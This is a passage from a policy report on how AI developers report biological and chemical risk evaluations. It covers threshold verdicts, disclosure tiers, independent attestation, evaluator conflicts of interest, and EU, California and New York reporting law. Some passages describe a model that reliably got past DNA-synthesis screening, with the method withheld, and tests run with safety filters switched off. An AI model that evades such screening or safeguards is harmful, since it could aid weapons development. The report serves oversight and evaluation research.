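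| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | CB-1 | Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | CB-2 | "Does not cross" |

Readers can tell from "Treating as High" which safeguards apply, but not how likely the developer thinks the model is to have the capability. Anthropic is more open about the doubt in its wording on CB-1, but that wording would also fit a model with either a 20% or a 95% chance of having crossed the threshold. Developers could remove much of this ambiguity by giving a rough probability, even one based on judgment.

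"Cannot rule out" is sound grounds for a precaution, because unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some biologists, while missing ones could contribute to a catastrophe. But it is almost empty as a description of the evidence, since it applies equally to a model that has barely passed an easy test and to one that would greatly improve a novice's chances of success. It can also reduce the incentive to investigate further. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections are already in place. That makes sense for its own release decision, but governments and other developers still need to know how much the danger has grown.

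The phrase "cannot rule out" can also be a useful early warning. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. The same sequence could occur in biology if a later model passes the four newer tests for the Critical threshold, on which Astra fell short.

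*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the main thresholds as red lines and adding levels between them, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Developers could then cite a level as the basis for decisions like Anthropic's extra protections for Mythos 5, and readers would learn more than they do from "not crossed".

### What would have changed the verdict

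A verdict is hard to trust if no result could have overturned it. STREAM therefore requires developers to state what evidence would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. Before testing, the developer in the sample answer tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One of the conditions is an uplift to novices of at least 30 percentage points. None of the three reports from spring 2025 contained concrete conditions like these.

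Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 partly meets this standard. The model reached at least one "notable" score on every automated test except the one about evading DNA-synthesis screening. Anthropic describes these tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a low score could have supported a verdict of "not crossed" on CB-2, but a high score could not establish that the model had crossed it.

The verdict depended instead on weaknesses that the company considers disqualifying. Two had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold (a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgment). Red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 added two more (misrepresenting conclusions in the scientific literature and poor calibration on technical details). These may well be real obstacles to making a novel weapon. But if developers can add new grounds for "not crossed" after seeing the results, a future model could overcome the original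 weaknesses and still be judged below the threshold. Anthropic could prevent this by stating now how much improvement on each weakness would change its verdict.

The threshold can also change. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic's earlier definition of CB-2 focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer one depends on whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and such a model might have crossed the earlier threshold. When a definition changes, the report should give the verdict under both versions so that readers can tell whether "not crossed" still means what it did a year earlier.

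### Fixed criteria or overall judgment

The main argument for fixing criteria in advance is that a company with a finished model and a release date has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous results generously. If the company has already registered its criteria, it can't adjust them to suit the results. Outsiders can also check whether it followed its own rule, which is impossible if the rule is "our experts considered all the evidence".

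Fixed criteria are unreliable if the tests behind them are flawed, though. Anthropic no longer trusts its DNA-screening test, and a rule written two years ago might still have depended on it. If a rule had said that a model crosses CB-2 when it reaches the first "notable" score on both of Anthropic's sequence tests, Mythos 5.1 would have crossed the threshold despite those weaknesses. Rules can also miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test. Judgment can take into account evidence that the rules leave out.

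But relying on judgment also has drawbacks. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic's verdict but warns that exercises requiring many hours of expert time may become impractical as models improve faster. It recommends new automated tests aimed at the main bottlenecks to causing catastrophic harm. These tests would also make fixed criteria more useful.

The two approaches work better together. A developer can register criteria as the default and depart from them if it publishes the reason. McCaslin and colleagues allow departures because new considerations may come to light, but they want the developer to acknowledge the change. Departures that lower the risk level should meet a higher standard of proof than those that raise it, because a company has a commercial reason to want a lower level.

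Anthropic handled one such change well, adding new scores without changing the standard the model has to meet. It found that two new ways of scoring the RNA task distinguished better between recent models, and it now reports them. But it still applies its "notable" thresholds to the original scores, for consistency with its earlier cards and with how the human participants were assessed.

### Time, disagreement and improvement after release

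STREAM also asks how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release. A rough number of days is enough for full credit. McCaslin and colleagues note that some teams have had only hours or days. A short review makes it less likely that someone noticed a broken test or a surprising transcript, though it doesn't make the verdict wrong.

Reports should describe notable disagreements about the verdict, or state that there were none. In the sample answer, three of eight team members object for different reasons, an outside panel supports the majority by two votes to one, and the company decides to retest sooner. A verdict of "below the threshold" would mean something quite different if the whole team had agreed. In its ChemBio section on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that outside chemists disagreed sharply about how helpful the model was, but doesn't say whether its own staff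 disagreed about the verdict.

Users often find better ways to use a model after its release, so a verdict can become outdated even if the model never changes. STREAM requires a statement about likely improvement over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months for an open-weight model. Full credit requires a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach the next threshold. Suppose a model scores 45% against a rule-out threshold of 50%, and the developer expects better prompting and tools to multiply scores by 1.3. The same model would then score 58.5%, so a score just below the threshold doesn't rule out the ability for long.

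The record below shows how a developer could report all this for the invented model Larch 2 on its 120-question test.

| Field | Entry for Larch 2 |
|---|---|
| Main score | 52% (95% interval 46–58%), mean of ten attempts per question; interval covers questions and attempts |
| Score with five times the token limit | 57% (51–63%) |
| Known errors outside the interval | Experts dispute 2% of the answer keys; no check for whether the model recognized the test |
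| Threshold | Whole interval below 60% rules out expert-level troubleshooting; no score on this test rules it in |
| Advance registration | 12 October 2026, with a government AI institute; no changes since |
| Verdict | Not ruled out; developer's estimate of the chance that the model has the ability: 30–50% |
| What would have changed it | Whole interval below 60% under both token limits |
| Time to consider results | Nine working days |
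| Disagreement | One of five reviewers wanted to use only the main score |
| Expected improvement | Three to five points within six months, from better prompts and tools |

The token limit determines the verdict in this example. At the standard limit the whole interval is below 60%, but at the higher limit part of the interval is above 60%. If the developer had registered the 60% threshold without specifying the test conditions, it could have chosen the more convenient result and still claimed to have followed its rule.

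## What may be withheld, and who checks it?

A developer could publish every entry in the Larch 2 records without helping an attacker. Real evaluations also produce material that is riskier to publish, such as questions about weapons and the model's answers. Reporting standards therefore let developers withhold some details, which readers must rely on someone else to check.

### How disclosure can do harm

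An information hazard is accurate information that could help someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, detailed information on completing critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens. A model's answers can be as hazardous as the test questions. If a model gives dangerous help during a test, publishing the full transcript would pass that help on to every reader.

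A report creates an attention hazard when it points people towards a route or tool they might have overlooked, even if it contains no technical detail. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. A list of a model's weaknesses could also help an attacker learn which parts of a project still need a human specialist.

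Publishing test questions can also ruin the test. If the questions and answers end up in training data, later models may memorize them, and their scores will no longer measure ability. SecureBio keeps some tasks completely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with those on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks was probably trained on them. SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to do better on particular tasks.

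Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A method that gets more out of a model could help competitors, and a private benchmark is expensive to build. Readers usually can't tell which reason applies. If a report leaves out the software that helped the model plan its work, the developer may be keeping a tool from attackers or rivals, or hiding that its testers made little effort. The Frontier Model Forum gives misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together as reasons for keeping training data private.

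McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. That case is a good reason not to let a company decide alone what is too sensitive to publish, though it isn't evidence that AI developers are hiding results.

### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's Preliminary Reporting Tiers, which it drew up from discussions with experts, take a precautionary approach. Evaluators share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard. The Frontier Model Forum divides the information as follows:

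- **Public:** the research question, the field of biology, the general method, participants' backgrounds, the models tested, example tasks, how the evaluators calculated the results, the main findings, the study's limitations and full results for public benchmarks.
- **Trusted networks:** fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed analysis and interpretation, and details of elicitation. These networks can include government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors.
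- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets. Only those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency, should see these. Evaluators may share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The tier can change with the results. For example, evaluators would normally name the model they tested, but not if it has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

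The table compares the tiers with what STREAM asks developers to publish.

| Field | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Research question public; full threat model for trusted networks | Type of attacker, type of agent and worrying capabilities |
| Example question | Public, redacted if necessary | Same |
| Human baseline | Public | Scores, participants and conditions |
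| Model version | Public, depending on the results | Exact version |
| Prompts, tools and scaffolding | Trusted networks; effort and general approach may be public | Description, with more detail for full credit |
| Further training | Training data private | Description of the data for full credit |
| Reasons for the verdict | General risk level public; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Score thresholds and what would have changed the verdict |
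| Uplift-study methods | General design and participants public; the rest for trusted networks or private | Preliminary advice only |

The fields outside the public tier are among the most important for comparing models. Under the Forum's tiers, a reader could learn that one model scored 60% and another 50%, and what experts scored, without learning that testers had trained the first model on similar problems.

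### How much the two proposals disagree

Part of the disagreement may be about wording. The Forum does not define a "fully specified" threat model, but the phrase suggests much more detail than STREAM's sample answer about a small group of novices. Including that sample answer in a public report could be consistent with both proposals.

The Forum is concerned that publishing elicitation methods could help malicious users get better performance from a model. Developers also can't take back a published method, and one that is harmless with today's model may be dangerous with the next. But readers need details of the method to interpret a low score, and outside researchers can't find mistakes in a method they haven't seen.

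The Frontier Model Forum says in a footnote that many of its experts wanted developers to publish elicitation details, but that there was not enough consensus to put these in the public tier. It suggests that developers could still publish the hours they spent and general principles such as the use of tools. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and people familiar with the companies' tests, and changed or removed criteria that these advisers considered potentially sensitive.

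STREAM is more convincing on most of these fields, because details such as the number of attempts and time limits are harmless. The Forum's caution makes more sense for a recipe, such as the exact data and settings that made a model better at virology. A developer could publish the size of the improvement and a general description of the data but withhold the recipe.

The Forum's default also seems too strict for uplift studies. Hong and colleagues published the tasks, success criteria and changes of plan for their 2025 laboratory trial, which showed readers why the trial had so little statistical power. But their tasks involved a harmless virus, and researchers would need to withhold much more from a study in which people plan real attacks. The right amount of disclosure therefore depends more on the task than on the type of study.

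Another idea from the Forum's discussions is to base how much is disclosed on the evaluation's result. Some experts argued that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and less of what the test found needs to be withheld. If the model has crossed a threshold, researchers might publish little beyond the overall risk level.

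This is sensible for a single result, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their strongest models as having passed the novice threshold. The most capable models would therefore have the least detailed reports on that threat, and readers could not see how much the danger was growing. The same principle would require fuller disclosure on the higher thresholds, where both companies still claim their models fall short.

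### How an attestation works

STREAM's solution is to have an independent body check what the public can't see. McCaslin and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The developer leaves the sensitive detail out of its model report.
2. It gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute.
3. The independent party writes an attestation about the information.
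4. The developer includes the attestation in the report and confirms that it shared the specific information.

McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria most likely to require withholding information, but developers may also withhold information under other criteria if they reasonably believe that publishing it would be against the public interest.

The value of an attestation depends on how specific it is. Suppose the developer of Larch 2 retests the model after training it on laboratory problems, and withholds the training method. An invented body, the Northgate Institute, could write either of these statements:

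| Vague attestation | Useful attestation |
|---|---|
| Northgate reviewed the developer's biological evaluations and considers them rigorous. | Northgate spent three weeks reading the full training method and 200 of the 1,200 answers. The training used about 4,000 laboratory problems, none of them from BenchFix, and raised the score by six points. Northgate believes that more training could add another two to five points. It agrees that publishing the method would help attackers. |

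With the useful version, a reader could compare the elicitation with another developer's without seeing the method. Northgate also confirms the reason for withholding it, which a reader could not judge from the redaction.

Even a good attestation doesn't certify that a model is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has written that the science is too new for independent evaluations to provide that assurance.

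### Rules for the checkers

An attestation is worth little if the developer controls the body that writes it. The main standard on evaluator independence is AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, founded and chairs the network. AEF-1 applies to evaluations of any risk and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

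SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its own principles for applying it. It asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and for another without filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and states publicly if its access was insufficient.

SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of testing, but never on terms that depend on the results. It discloses the funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing.

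SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate. Developers see it in advance and can identify confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavorable. SecureBio withholds hazardous material if the topic is covered by the BioTIER prompts it thinks models should refuse, or if outside experts advise it to do so. It then states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions, which is useful because readers can ignore those that don't.

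### Two pre-release assessments

SecureBio's work on two OpenAI models shows how much access matters. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters off but the models' trained refusals still active. The refusals hardly affected the question-and-answer tests, but GPT-5.5 refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the rest.

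SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 refused fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's result included its filters. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts after release. Leaving the filter settings out of the report would have made GPT-5.5 look less safe.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied the helpful-only version that revealed the model's skill at evading DNA-synthesis screening. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

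SecureBio's summary of the screening result is a good example of how to report a hazardous finding, because it shows how serious the finding is without revealing much that an attacker could use. SecureBio states that the model reliably found a way past a commercial screening system, and that the method was already known and would be inconvenient to use in practice. It does not name the method or the system.

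In these assessments, SecureBio ran its own tests on the models, which provide a second opinion on what a model can do. They are not quite attestations in STREAM's sense, because SecureBio did not vouch for details missing from OpenAI's reports. If OpenAI had described its elicitation too vaguely, SecureBio's scores would not supply the missing details. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card gives SecureBio's tests their own section, next to one on tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so readers can compare the company's account with SecureBio's.

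### Access, money and conflicts of interest

Outside evaluators still depend on developers for access. In a technical report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member firms arrange such assessments "where appropriate". A regulator may have legal power to demand documents, but a private evaluator has to be on good terms with the company to test its next model.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not deal with this pressure. He also finds gaps in its conflict-of-interest rules. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. He cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which the answer on simultaneous employment was "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. He links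 to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about past ties as well, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling its evaluator, but according to Bak-Coleman it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling that evaluator. This matters for comparability because a competitor could gain from an unflattering result. Adding questions to the checklist would easily close both gaps.

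A broader problem is that the evaluators belong to a small community. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes shared funders among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, and staff who move between them and the AI industry. These ties do not prove that anyone softened a finding, and SecureBio did publish an unflattering refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Forum's members wrote AEF-1, and evaluators fill in its checklist themselves, so the standard provides disclosure more than enforcement.

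Evaluators also depend on AI companies for money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. An evaluator's income would then depend less on any one company's approval, though the industry would still be paying. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organization to handle both funding and accreditation. This seems the stronger proposal because it would also address the companies' choice of assessor.

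### Short visits and vague statements

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, which was long enough for benchmarks and expert conversations but too short for an uplift study like the eight-week laboratory trial. Outside evaluators on such a schedule can check some of a developer's evidence, but they can't replace the slowest and most informative tests.

Evaluators could have more time if they were embedded in AI companies. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed that September to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, warns that this access may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

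The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It would allow companies to redact findings only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as public safety or intellectual property. Adding a time limit would improve STREAM's procedure, because an attestation could then state when the developer must publish the detail or justify withholding it again. Companies could still keep commercial secrets under the letter's terms, because intellectual property is a permitted reason for redaction.

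Evaluators also have to disclose enough about their own work. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for describing the context of an evaluation, found that most existing reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access. Two attestations that call a test "rigorous" can't be compared if one evaluator read every transcript and the other attended a presentation.

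Readers need to know the model version and test setup even when the same evaluator tests both models. SecureBio's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a score of 68% on World Class Bio, "about nine percentage points above" GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for the older model. Its April report gave a score of 53.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The later comparison may have used the released model or a different test setup, but the summary doesn't specify which. A reader comparing scores across the two documents would calculate an improvement of almost 15 points, rather than the roughly nine that SecureBio reports.

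## What do laws and codes require developers to report?

Governments can legally require developers to disclose information that outside evaluators would otherwise see only with the developer's consent. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. The EU and California laws are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover help with biological and chemical weapons, but none requires particular tests or a standard format for the results.

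### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

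The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code for the European Commission. Signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements some other way, and the Commission uses the Code to help judge those alternatives, according to GovAI.

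Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. A developer therefore can't dismiss biology as irrelevant to its model. But the Code treats the four kinds of weapon as one risk and doesn't require separate results for each, so a report with eight biology tests and no chemistry test could comply.

### The Model Report

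A signatory must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The full text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires the report to include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with a description of the tests and how the developer ran and scored them;
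- how testers elicited the model's best performance;
- how the scores compare with human baselines "where applicable", and across model versions and test settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had.

The random samples are stricter than STREAM's single example question, because the developer can't choose them. The AI Office can also ask for more.

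The developer has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how much safety margin it allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning. It must compare the risk from the safeguarded model with the risk from the fully elicited model. It must also list the topics the model should refuse. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking that list against the developer's advertising and its own evaluations, which could reveal missing topics.

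The Code sets standards for the evaluations as well as the report. Evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the same three aims as the RAND checklist. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, and outside evaluators should also get adequate time. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. A shorter period doesn't necessarily breach the Code, since the 20 days aren't a fixed minimum, but it does need a good reason.

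The Code is much looser on statistics. It mentions sample sizes, significance tests, blinded grading and agreement between graders, but only as examples of ways a developer might show validity. A signatory could leave out confidence intervals and argue that it had shown validity in another way.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify as similarly safe, the model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The earlier model must itself have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. This requirement should prevent the ratcheting described above, because small increases can't build up over a long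 chain of models.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version on time. Companies must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if their case for the model's safety has materially weakened.

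The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make safeguards less effective. The summary needs to describe the results and safeguards only at a high level, so "the model remained below our threshold for biological weapons" might be enough to report the results.

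This arrangement resembles STREAM's procedure for withheld details, except that the Code doesn't provide for a public attestation. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare two models when nobody else can.

### Enforcement and the Commission's own tests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

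The AI Office's power to run evaluations could do more to make results comparable than the Model Report. If the office gave two companies' models the same questions under the same conditions, readers would not have to reconcile two descriptions of the test setup. The office has already commissioned tests for this purpose. In February 2026, SecureBio announced that it was part of a consortium, led by the research organization FAR.AI, that had won the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

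Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests such as the VCT for the Commission, write new ones where there are gaps, and measure how human experts perform. The new tests and baselines matter most, because the best models already outscore all the virologists who took the VCT. Others will benefit only if the AI Office publishes at least summary scores.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a company could have to report on a model in the EU but not in California. The most important duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

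*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires every developer it covers to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

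A catastrophic risk includes a model providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical or biological weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. In effect, this sets a baseline of public sources without AI, so a developer presumably couldn't dismiss its model's help by pointing out that a rival's chatbot offers the same help. However, the law doesn't require developers to report any comparison with this baseline.

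Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No independent body has to check their reasons.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer committed in its framework to run an uplift study for every major model, skipping one could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. But the requirement to follow the framework does little to constrain a developer that makes few commitments in it.

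The legislature called in its findings for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law made reporting mandatory but did little to standardize it, since two summaries can both comply without sharing a single test or measure.

### New York's RAISE Act and the threat of a federal override

Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same maximum penalty, $1 million per violation.

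The amended act differs by giving New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to specify what a summary of a biological evaluation must contain without a new statute, which could make summaries easier to compare.

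Either state's law could still lose its force. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it. Congress has considered several ways of doing so:

- A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks and bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
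- Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that they had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

No federal law appears to have displaced either state's reporting duties as of early December 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

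### The duties compared

The table shows how these rules treat the details from earlier sections. "Left to the developer" means a rule covers the subject in general terms but lets the developer decide what to report. California and New York share a column because New York modeled its amended act on California's, and the entries describe the duties of large developers.

| Field | EU Code: report to the AI Office | EU Code: public summary | California and New York |
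|---|---|---|---|
| Setup: tests, scoring and elicitation | Required, but the level of detail varies | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| Sample answers | Required: at least five, chosen at random | Left to the developer | Absent |
| Human baseline | Required "where applicable" | Left to the developer | Absent |
| Uplift study | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Absent |
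| Description of safeguards | Required, including limitations | Required at a high level | Left to the developer |
| Safeguard test results | Required, but the developer chooses the measure | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| Over-refusal rate | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Uncertainty in the score | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Absent |
| Uncertainty in the conclusion | Required: safety margin and conditions that would undermine it | Left to the developer | Absent |
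| Outside evaluators | Required: available reports, or a reason for having none | Left to the developer | Required: extent of involvement |

These duties may not cover some biological models, because both regimes focus on general-purpose models and some of the most relevant tools are specialized. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) find the AI Act ambiguous about models such as ESM3, which works with proteins, and argue that their providers should have to assess the same risks. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* criticizes the Commission's guidelines for using a technical definition that conflicts with the Act's evident concern about biology.

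### GovAI's proposals for the EU

GovAI's October 2026 report on biological risk has the most detailed proposals for closing the gaps in the EU's rules. GovAI says developers' evaluations are hard to compare because of the discretion the current rules allow. GovAI isn't disinterested, since it belongs to the consortium developing tests for the Commission, but the table supports its explanation. The report has four priorities besides a standard format for uplift.

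GovAI wants developers to evaluate the risks of trusted-access services, which are for vetted users, as well as the risks of the public service. The Code already requires a developer to describe how its model versions differ in safeguards and risk. For a service like GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which has no real-time filter, a developer could meet that requirement with a paragraph, without testing the vetting.

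**Monitoring after release.** Developers should have set processes for spotting, escalating and reporting biological risks. The Code's deadlines for incident reports apply only after someone has been harmed or a system has failed. For example, a company has 10 days to report after learning that its model was involved in a death. With biological weapons, the useful warnings come earlier, such as when a user gets past a filter and obtains dangerous instructions. The Code requires an updated Model Report if such a near miss materially undermines the safety case, but the developer decides whether it does.

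GovAI repeats its June call for developers to report how well their safeguards work and resist attack. The Code requires testing safeguards under attack but doesn't name a benchmark, so each developer can use its own prompts.

**Thresholds tied to named responses.** The Code asks only for a high-level description of the protections that each risk level requires. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a more specific commitment for cyberattacks. Before releasing a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who use its advanced hacking abilities. An equivalent rule for biology would let outsiders check whether two companies that reached the same level had applied the same protection.

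Developers could adopt many of these ideas now, but some need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

### One report for three regimes

One set of documents could already cover much of what the three regimes require, because California accepts a system card and the EU accepts a link to a public report. METR's template combines the Code and SB 53 in a single safety framework and marks the source of each passage. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers one reporting standard for SB 53, RAISE and the Code, for models that companies use internally before release.

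Shared templates would save companies work and make it easier for readers to find information. They would make ChemBio scores comparable only if they also specified details such as the answer format and how to treat refusals. METR's template is a framework for managing risk, and Delaney's standard covers only internal use, so neither specifies these details.

### How much detail the law should fix

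The main argument for leaving the details to developers is that the science is young. The Code's drafters call finding the best methods "an evolving challenge" and want to reward better ones. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the draft had sharper reporting commitments instead of key performance indicators. A 2025 law that required a comparison with the average virologist on the VCT would already be out of date, which supports this caution.

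Reporting can also burden companies. The Code's chairs assumed that its systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. A small company far behind the leaders would gain little from preparing a long report, so the Code lets smaller companies give less detail. SB 53 exempts them from its risk summaries.

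Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) replies that the law should let agencies set and revise standards. Under SB 53, a state agency instead recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, and the legislature can ignore these recommendations. The Code's chairs similarly asked for a regular review, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

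Martino Lena rejects fixed safety standards but wants a fixed list of decisions that developers must explain. Her example is OpenAI's choice to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in capability tests. OpenAI disclosed this choice, but did not say in the model's card that it was a judgment about whether overestimating or underestimating the model would be worse. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of such decisions and that each developer record its choice and reasons. The Office could then see which companies were outliers.

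Reporting is a better target for regulation than the tests themselves. A required benchmark may be obsolete in a year, but readers will still need the number of questions, the treatment of refusals and the margin of error. Reporting these details would also add little work, since signatories already have to describe their tests and scoring to the AI Office. The stronger objection is that a detailed rule could discourage companies from running uplift studies, which are expensive and which the law doesn't require.

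## Do reporting standards make results comparable across developers?

The case for requiring these details, whether through government rules or a voluntary standard, depends on whether they help readers compare models. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving people pairs of model reports, some written to a standard and some not, and measuring how often they correctly judge which model is more capable or recognize that they can't tell.

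Indirect evidence suggests that a reporting standard mostly helps readers see when two results aren't comparable. Making them comparable usually requires developers to run the same test in the same way. This evidence comes from an audit of 2025 reports, the reports published since, studies of older standards in other fields, and outside testing of several companies' models.

### The 2025 audit

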